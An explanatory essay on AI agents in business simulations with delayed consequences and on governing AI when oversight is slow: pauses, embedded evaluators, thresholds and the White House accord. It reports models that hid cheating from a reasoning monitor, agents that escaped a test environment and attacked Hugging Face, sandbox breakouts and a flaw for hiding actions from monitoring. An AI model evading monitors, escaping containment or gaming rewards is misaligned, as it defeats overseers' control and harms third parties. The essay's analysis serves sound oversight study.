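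When Jiang and colleagues gave the wholesaler, distributor or manufacturer agent a stronger model, that agent's own costs fell but the supply chain's total costs rose. Each agent's goal was to minimise its own costs, and the stronger model did this at the others' expense. A company that introduces AI in one department and looks only at that department's costs could miss the same kind of harm.

Letting every agent see everyone's stock reduced the swings in all of Jiang and colleagues' versions. But Long and colleagues found that stock information often made their agents' orders more erratic, so a company can't assume that more information will help.

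### Ninety days at a wholesaler

The beer game has been in textbooks for decades, and its players choose one number a week. In SMB Bench, a longer and less familiar task, an AI model buys fruit and vegetables for a simulated wholesaler for 90 days. It must work out from the business records how its earlier decisions are affecting sales. The task comes from *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026), a preprint dated 24 November from Oro AI, a company in San Francisco.

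The records can mislead the model because they leave out customers who wanted to buy from an empty shelf, so a shortage looks like low demand. In some versions, restaurants that receive less than they ordered also cut their later orders. After three weeks of deliveries that are 10 per cent short, the wholesaler loses two-thirds of these restaurants' business. The model can protect these customers by arranging emergency local supplies at about two and a half times the wholesale price. Each morning is a new conversation, so the model has to keep its own notes.

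Bansal and colleagues scored 859 runs by 16 leading models and compared them with a fixed rule that buys enough from the cheapest supplier to cover expected demand until the next delivery, plus another day and a half of demand. The rule earned $6,412 per quarter on average, and only three models earned more. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged $7,749, while the worst model lost $8,667. A program that follows experienced wholesalers' practices earned $10,795. All these comparisons are with programs, so they don't show whether a human buyer would do better than the models.

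The models often recorded a problem without solving it. Bansal and colleagues found 136 cases in which one of nine models had written a demand forecast in its notes. In 107 cases, the model stocked less than 60 per cent of its own forecast. After broccoli ran out seven days in a row, GPT-6 Astra noted the shortage but kept ordering too little, and broccoli ran out on nine of the next ten days. When the researchers replayed 50 such episodes with orders that followed from the notes, the value of the business rose by 1.3 to 2.7 per cent of sales.

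The models were also slow to respond when customers left. Short deliveries drove customers away in 323 quarters, and the models connected falling orders with their own short deliveries in 69 of them (21.4 per cent). They both made the connection and protected every account within three days in only 12 (3.7 per cent). On day 33 of one run, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 attributed the falling orders to outside demand, and it did not start protecting accounts until day 71.

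These percentages probably understate how well the models did. A model that protected its customers from the start would have had few falling orders to explain, yet it would count as a failure on both measures. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had protected every account by day 14, and GPT-6 Astra had protected nearly all. The notes may leave out some of what influenced a decision. Bansal and colleagues chose situations where delayed effects cost a lot of money, so the results may not apply to an ordinary quarter.

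One run by Gemini 4 Argon shows how a model can learn from a delayed effect. The model protected two customer accounts on day 2. By day 10, the four unprotected accounts had cut their orders by about half, while the protected two had not. The model compared the two groups and protected the other four accounts that morning. Doll and Hill used this method to study smoking, but the model had only six accounts to compare.

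Deb and Krishnan (2026), in *STOCKTAKE*, measured separately how well AI models identified problems and how well they acted on them. Four models each ran a simulated electronics importer through 50 different 26-week scenarios and explained every order in writing. The models identified 84 to 88 per cent of hidden problems, such as a failing supplier, usually within a week. But two of the four had higher costs than a simple rule that ignored every warning sign, even though those two had identified problems slightly faster than the others.

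Some scenarios combined a congested port with rising demand. Goods ordered during the congestion would arrive just as it ended, so the seemingly sensible choice to wait for the port to clear before ordering more led to losses. Other losses came from paying more for protection than it was worth. Unlike most beer game players, these models usually worked out what was wrong, but they chose a poor response. An overseer using such a model might notice problems sooner but not correct them any sooner.

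Training can help a model act on a diagnosis. Bansal and colleagues had an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, take over earlier runs partway through, and rewarded it for earning more than the original buyer. After training, it mentioned the effects of empty shelves about as often as before, but withdrew protection from customers about once a quarter instead of six times. Its average profit rose by $1,489, with a standard error of $1,133, so the gain could be due to chance, and it still lost money. It kept its commitments to customers but held too little stock and had to spend heavily on emergency supplies.

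### Why the results differ

Hogarth's distinction between kind and wicked environments explains much of the difference. AI models do well when a task is short, repeats often and gives clear feedback. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with 120 people in a game where players repeatedly drew cards from four decks. Two of the decks paid more per card but lost money in the long run because of occasional penalties. All five models learned to avoid these decks, and did so better than the people. The game required players to put long-term gains ahead of immediate ones, but every card showed its result at once.

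The wholesaler's environment is closer to wicked, because the effects of a short delivery appear weeks later, after dozens of other decisions, and the records don't show all of the damage. The beer game falls between these two, because its corrections arrive late but its rules are known.

People can still do much better than AI in a long and varied task. In *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026), eight AI models ran a simulated online shop for a year, with complaints and refunds arriving well after the sale. Three people with no experience of online selling finished with about 218,000 yuan on average. The best model averaged about 59,000, though most of the models beat a simple rule.

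Delayed complaints don't explain most of that gap. The system with the lowest rate of problem orders, which used GPT-5.6 Sol, had problems with 9.2 per cent of its orders, compared with 12.5 per cent for the people, but it handled only about a third as many orders. The people built much bigger businesses and paid more in fines. With only three human players, the size of the gap is also uncertain.

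Newer models are not always better at investing for the future. Allen and McDonald (2026), in *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, used a business-school exercise in which a battery company divides its research budget between an established product and a new technology over eight periods. Several models from early 2025 scored above the average of 249 MBA students. Later models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, scored below it because they concentrated on the established product. These later models earned high profits, however, and a different scoring rule might have favoured them, since the score partly rewarded sales of the new technology at the end of the exercise.

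AI models are not necessarily patient, even though they do not age or leave office. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Goli and Singh in which GPT-4 discounted later rewards more steeply than people do. GPT-4 is old now, and developers may be able to train more patient models. A larger advantage of AI is that a model can practise on thousands of simulated years in the time a manager takes to live through one, and every copy can use what it learns. But the model learns how the simulation works, and nobody has a reliable simulation of what a pension reform or a new technology will do over 40 years.

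### Forecasting, monitoring and simulation

People can also use AI to inform decisions they still make themselves. Forecasting is the most obvious use, because predictive control depends on it. Price and colleagues (2024) reported in *Nature* that GenCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind, forecast the weather up to 15 days ahead more accurately than the leading European system on 97 per cent of the measures they compared. An earlier storm warning gives a city more time to evacuate. But weather forecasters have decades of daily records to learn from, and they find out within days whether they were right.

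Political and economic forecasts are harder. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that people with outstanding forecasting records still beat the best AI model it had tested, with an average error score of 0.081 against 0.101. It projected that AI would catch up around November 2026, with a wide margin of uncertainty. Even if AI has caught up, these tests can't quickly score forecasts about the distant future. A model that predicts next month's inflation well may predict a law's effects in 2050 poorly.

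AI can also monitor systems that produce too much for people to read. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, had one AI model watch another that sometimes cheated on programming tasks. The monitor caught 95 per cent of the cheating when it could read the other model's written reasoning, but 60 per cent when it could see only the model's actions. The researchers then trained the monitored model with penalties for reasoning that revealed cheating. With enough training, the model still cheated but stopped writing about it. A monitor can therefore become less useful if developers train models to satisfy it.

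Deb and Krishnan's results suggest dividing the work between models and managers. If a model usually spots a failing supplier within a week but often responds badly, a manager could use its warnings and choose the response by a tested rule. This could help managers notice problems sooner without adding the model's mistakes to the response. However, Deb and Krishnan did not test this combination, and managers also make mistakes.

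Simulation could let an overseer test a policy before adopting it. Zhang and colleagues gave AI models the same instructions as human participants in nine published experiments on business decisions, including Croson and Donohue's beer game. The models usually reproduced the direction of each effect, but the distribution of their answers often differed from people's. This matters when the outcome depends on a minority, as when a city planning an evacuation needs to know how many people will refuse to leave. A simulation that predicts only the typical resident's behavior accurately could badly underestimate that number. Zhang and colleagues used older models with their reasoning modes switched off, so newer ones may do better.

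### More systems to oversee

Overseers who use an AI system to help them also have to check that system. Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, of which 20 are harmful. An AI monitor that catches 95 per cent of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones will find 19 of the 20, but it will also raise about 1,000 false alarms. Someone then has to review more than 50 alerts for each harmful action the monitor finds. The company could use a second AI system to sort the alerts, but it would have to check that system too.

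Extra AI checkers may share the faults of the AI they check. Asking Qwen-3 4B for an order 100 times did not correct its mistakes, because it made similar ones each time. Copies of a model that review one another's work could therefore accept the same mistakes. Different models or simple fixed limits are more likely to catch such errors, though models trained on similar data may still share weaknesses. Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" suggests that people who rely on an AI may lose the skills they need to notice when it is wrong.

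These are reasons to test the whole arrangement, including the people, but they don't show that using AI always makes oversight harder. A thermostat needs occasional checking, but it saves far more attention than it takes. To judge a monitor, a company can measure how much work it creates and compare that with how much it saves.

### Gradual disempowerment

Even helpful AI systems could eventually leave people with less control. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. People can therefore influence these institutions by striking, refusing to cooperate or taking their money elsewhere. If AI does most of the work, people lose much of that influence.

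This could happen without anyone intending it or any AI rebelling. A company replaces its staff with AI because its competitors have done so, and a government relies on AI advice because it is quicker and usually better. These losses of human influence can then reinforce each other. For example, a government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to voters who want to restrict them. Kulveit and colleagues think people could end up permanently unable to influence the systems they depend on, even for basic needs.

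If they are right, each decision to hand over work reduces human influence a little. The benefits appear at once, but the loss may become obvious only after people have too little influence left to reverse it. This would be worse than an ordinary delay in responding, because people's ability to correct the problem would shrink during the delay.

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied on the forum LessWrong that he doubts this would happen if developers could cheaply make AI systems do what their users intend. People could then ask their own AI systems to protect their interests, for example by warning them if they were losing influence. He worries more that a small group might use AI to seize power. In 2021, Paul Christiano made a similar objection to an earlier version of the argument.

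The objection is strongest if most people have capable AI advisers that serve them, and can act together on the advice. An adviser that serves one person well doesn't remove the pressure to compete. It might correctly tell a factory owner that replacing the workforce will reduce human influence, but that refusing will bankrupt the factory. The players in Hauser's experiments had the same difficulty until a vote bound all of them. Advisers might help people reach binding agreements, but someone would still have to enforce them.

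Nobody has yet shown that gradual disempowerment is happening, and it would be hard to measure. A fall in wages' share of national income would be consistent with it, but trade, weaker unions or higher rents can also lower that share. Governments could learn more by recording which decisions they have handed to AI, how often officials overrule it, and whether they could still do the work without it.

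## How could AI be governed when oversight is slow?

Suppose a harm from AI doubles every four months and a government takes a year to respond. The harm will have grown eightfold by the time the response takes effect. The government could slow the technology, respond faster, act on a forecast, or keep the technology's use limited enough to reverse. Rules that lengthened the doubling time to eight months would reduce the growth to 2.8 times, as would responding in six months. If a forecast let the government start eight months early, the harm would double only once before the response took effect. Restricting the technology to a few users would not change the growth rate, but the harm would start smaller and people could still withdraw the technology if it went wrong.

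### Slowing the technology

In July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Its initial 1,134 signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). They wanted the American government to help build tools for slowing AI in case that ever became necessary, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi argues for starting early because companies and governments that have not laid the groundwork may be unable to coordinate when they need to.

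Amodei went further in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He feared that within six to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet. He wanted companies to improve their models more slowly, without halting training, and thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He had seen little point in the pause that others proposed in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling strong ones. By his argument, the value of a slowdown depends on how much safety work people do in the extra time.

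So far, companies have slowed down separately and briefly:

| Company | Trigger | What it stopped | Length | Over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced August 2026 | Agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face | Training aimed at releasing its latest models | Two weeks | Yes |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | A model got limited internet access through a configuration error | Training of its most capable models | 11 days | Yes, on 1 October |
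| Anthropic, announced November 2026 | No incident | The start of training for its next model | At least six weeks | No, due to end in January |

During the first pause, OpenAI also moved resources to safety and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August (Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). During the second, it had teams of agents try to break out of their own restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that some of them reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI then fixed. Even a very short pause can therefore produce useful work. Anthropic wanted its delay mainly to protect its model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what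 its developers intend (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

If AI's abilities double every four months, six weeks is about a third of a doubling and 11 days is less than a tenth. A single pause also doesn't change the growth rate, so once training resumes, an overseer has the same 5.8-month limit. Raising that limit would require slowing every generation of models.

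Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes a law to slow AI development. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, except for safety work. If each generation now takes six months and the rule adds a full 90 days, the doubling time would rise from four months to six, and the delay limit from 5.8 months to 8.7. The real effect would be smaller, because people and older models could keep working during the wait. Anthropic is trying a voluntary 14-day version.

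A company that slows down alone may lose its lead without slowing anyone else. Amodei considers six weeks a substantial sacrifice because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to a game in which each player does better by continuing, whatever the others do, even though all might be better off if everyone stopped. Hauser's players solved a similar problem with a binding vote. AI companies cannot simply hold such a vote because, as Amodei acknowledges, some agreements to limit progress would be legally difficult without government support.

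They would also need to check on each other. Anthropic told investors in October that it was delaying training by more than a month, but Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one. Even this critic believes that some delay took place, because lying in a share prospectus carries legal risks. But a rival deciding whether to pause as well would want better evidence.

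### Noticing problems and deciding sooner

An outside evaluator who works inside an AI company can see a problem during training, long before the public could. Amodei borrowed the idea from banking, where some government supervisors work alongside a bank's staff. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company computers and access to its internal systems, though not to customer data or the design of its models. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks and incidents but can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public. Other evaluators have less freedom. For example, SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs permission to publish.

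Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, which gives the evaluators a reason not to upset the companies. There are also very few evaluators for the amount of work. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He adds that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi praises the commitment but argues that companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Outsiders can lose access to evidence, such as the evidence Anthropic removed from METR's November report.

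Evaluators can report a problem but cannot make a company fix it. If a company takes a week to notice a fault and six months to correct it, an evaluator who spots the fault on the first day saves six days.

A company's incident reports can warn people outside it. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI reviewed its models' activity and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Airlines became safer partly by collecting similar reports. But a company can report only what it notices. METR and Redwood Research found a flaw in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but neither evaluator has verified this.

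A government can decide faster if it sets up a regulator in advance, because it then doesn't need a new law for each AI model. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. He wants independent experts to test models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and a government agency to have the power to block or withdraw a model that fails. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that he based this proposal on the American aviation regulator, which inspects aircraft designs before they fly.

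Aviation also shows how this can fail, since regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX only after its second crash. Legal power speeds up the response only if officials are willing to act on incomplete evidence, which means they will sometimes ground a safe aircraft or block a useful AI model.

### Thresholds set in advance

A threshold is a level of ability at which a company or regulator has promised to take a particular step. Like a trading halt, it lets people make a hard decision before they are under pressure.

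OpenAI's safety framework has a threshold called "Critical" for models that could carry out serious cyberattacks on well-defended systems without human help. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra would reach this level, and it paused internal work on the model except where that work met stricter controls. On 1 September, it declared Astra its first Critical model in cybersecurity. Two days later, it began releasing a version that refuses advanced hacking requests to selected customers. Only a small group of testers was to have the full abilities. Crossing the threshold led OpenAI to restrict the release but did not prevent it.

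Choosing a threshold requires a forecast of how fast an ability will grow. Suppose new safeguards take eight months to build and a dangerous ability doubles every four months. Work on the safeguards has to start when the ability is at a quarter of the dangerous level. If the doubling time then falls to two months, the ability will grow sixteenfold in those eight months, so the company should have started at a sixteenth of the dangerous level. OpenAI had little time between its own thresholds. It first treated a new model as "High", the level below "Critical", in February 2026, about seven months before Astra.

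The people who set a threshold may also abandon it. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped the pledge when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Semafor and Transformer reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Similarly, a council may sincerely plan a repair and then postpone it when the bill arrives. Anthropic has a reasonable defence, because stopping alone might let a less careful company take the lead. Nine months later, it also chose to delay training, although no pledge required it. But competitors and governments can't plan around a promise that a company can withdraw when keeping it would put the company at a disadvantage.

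Amodei now wants the law to set such limits. Regulators would block models that passed certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety, and a qualified agency would set the levels. Diario TI notes that he proposes no figures. A law is harder to drop than a company policy, though legislators can postpone it, as the EU did with its rules for high-risk systems.

### Keeping mistakes reversible

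In a staged release, a company gives a new model to a few users and adds more if nothing goes wrong. It keeps the model on its own computers so that it can withdraw access. Anthropic held its Mythos model back from February to June 2026, and Amodei later said this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches. Restricted access also hurts the public, because a hospital without access to a powerful model cannot use it to find the holes in its own network, while a criminal may find them with another company's model.

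Companies may find it easier to withhold new AI abilities from the public than to slow their research. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed Amodei's call for pacing. He added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could keep new abilities from the public (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*).

A trial without a serious accident does not show that a model is safe. If one person using the model would have a serious accident once in every 100,000 months on average, a trial with 1,000 users has about a 1 per cent chance of producing one in its first month. Ten million users would have about 100 accidents a month. Even if the trial reveals no problems, it limits the damage the model could do during that time.

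Staged release also does not prevent harm that occurs before release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were taking part in OpenAI's own tests. Amodei therefore wants companies to assess risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally. A company can also lose control of an unreleased model through theft, because nobody can recall a stolen copy. This is a good reason for Anthropic to improve its security before it trains the next model.

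### Which measures need a forecast?

In 1955, the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether humanity could survive technology. He expected most first guesses about its effects to be wrong, and put his hope in "a long sequence of small, correct decisions" (quoted in Nielsen, 2024, *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*).

Embedded evaluators, incident reports and staged release suit this advice, because they can help with a problem that nobody predicted. A standing regulator can too, if the law gives it broad enough powers. These measures work only if somebody notices a problem while there is still time to correct it. Thresholds depend much more on prediction, since someone has to decide in advance which abilities are dangerous and estimate how long the safeguards will take to build.

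Slowing AI development requires less detailed predictions. If AI's abilities take longer to double, overseers have more time to deal with any harm that grows with those abilities, including harms nobody has foreseen. But people still have to predict whether the extra time is worth the drawbacks of slowing down, and a temporary slowdown has to come at the right time.

Small corrections are not enough if the first mistake is fatal. Nielsen worries that science may discover "recipes for ruin", simple and cheap methods that would let a small group do catastrophic damage. Nobody knows of one today. He thinks the only defence against some might be to leave a branch of research alone. People would then have to act on a forecast, however poor.

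Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders make a similar judgement about AI. Their bill would permanently ban systems too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Amodei replies that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build such systems first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build them safely. thezvi objects that Amodei gives no reason for this last belief and does not explain how he would find out if he was wrong.

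### The case against slowing down

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, argues that the long-term effects of slowing AI are too uncertain to outweigh its near-term benefits. If nobody can tell whether a decision today will make the world better or worse in 1,000 years, even an official spokesman for future generations would not know which side to take. The benefits of faster medical research are much easier to foresee. About 60 million people die each year. If AI could eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean six million more deaths. Amodei also takes the harm of delay seriously, since his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later.

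Barnett's argument is strong against sacrificing people now for a guess about the distant future, but weaker against Amodei's fear of a disaster within a year or so. Suppose such a disaster could kill all eight billion people alive today. A one-year delay that led to six million deaths would still save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of the disaster by a tenth of a percentage point. The disagreement is then about whether delay would reduce the risk at all. Delay might increase the risk if careful companies slowed down and others didn't, and nobody can reliably measure such a small change in risk.

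Some opponents think an industry-wide slowdown is unnecessary. ETV Bharat reported in September that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, took this view and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. Companies have paused when something frightened them, but the two OpenAI pauses followed incidents. Leaving the decision to each company also gives no protection against the one with the worst judgement.

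Others worry about losing to another country. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" (Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). If the United States stopped for a year and China did not, dangerous systems might arrive almost as soon, under a government that Americans could not influence. Amodei proposes keeping advanced chips from China so that American companies could slow down without losing their lead (The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). But this makes it harder to persuade China to slow down too. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called his plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

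An international agreement would also need inspection. Anthropic has suggested treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. Inspectors could count missiles, but a training run can look much like other work in a data centre. The two governments have agreed on a more modest step, a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

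Rules can also come too early and miss what turns out to matter, as the EU's first draft of its AI Act did. Early rules may be hardest on small companies, which have fewer lawyers. California and New York tried to avoid this by applying parts of their laws only to developers with at least $500 million in yearly revenue, but start-ups dispute that this spares them extra work, according to Lawfare. These problems are a better argument for narrow rules that legislators can easily revise than for no rules.

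### The White House accord

The American government has so far chosen voluntary checks. On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), the one-page document commits each company to four kinds of oversight. The company monitors its models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent committee of the board supervises all three.

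These checks could help companies notice problems sooner, but they do not slow development. The accord doesn't create a government auditor or specify how anyone should test a model (Business Standard's *US AI accord*). Two companies could therefore pass audits that used very different tests. The signatories accepted that the measures might later become law (Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*).

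Five days after the signing, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, which has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Officials met the companies on 3 December and agreed that the companies would form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have their board committees review compliance by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

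If the companies keep to these dates, the minimum standards will be in place four months after the signing, far less time than New York's RAISE Act took. The accord could move faster partly because it left the details to the companies and gave nobody the power to punish a company that ignores the standards.
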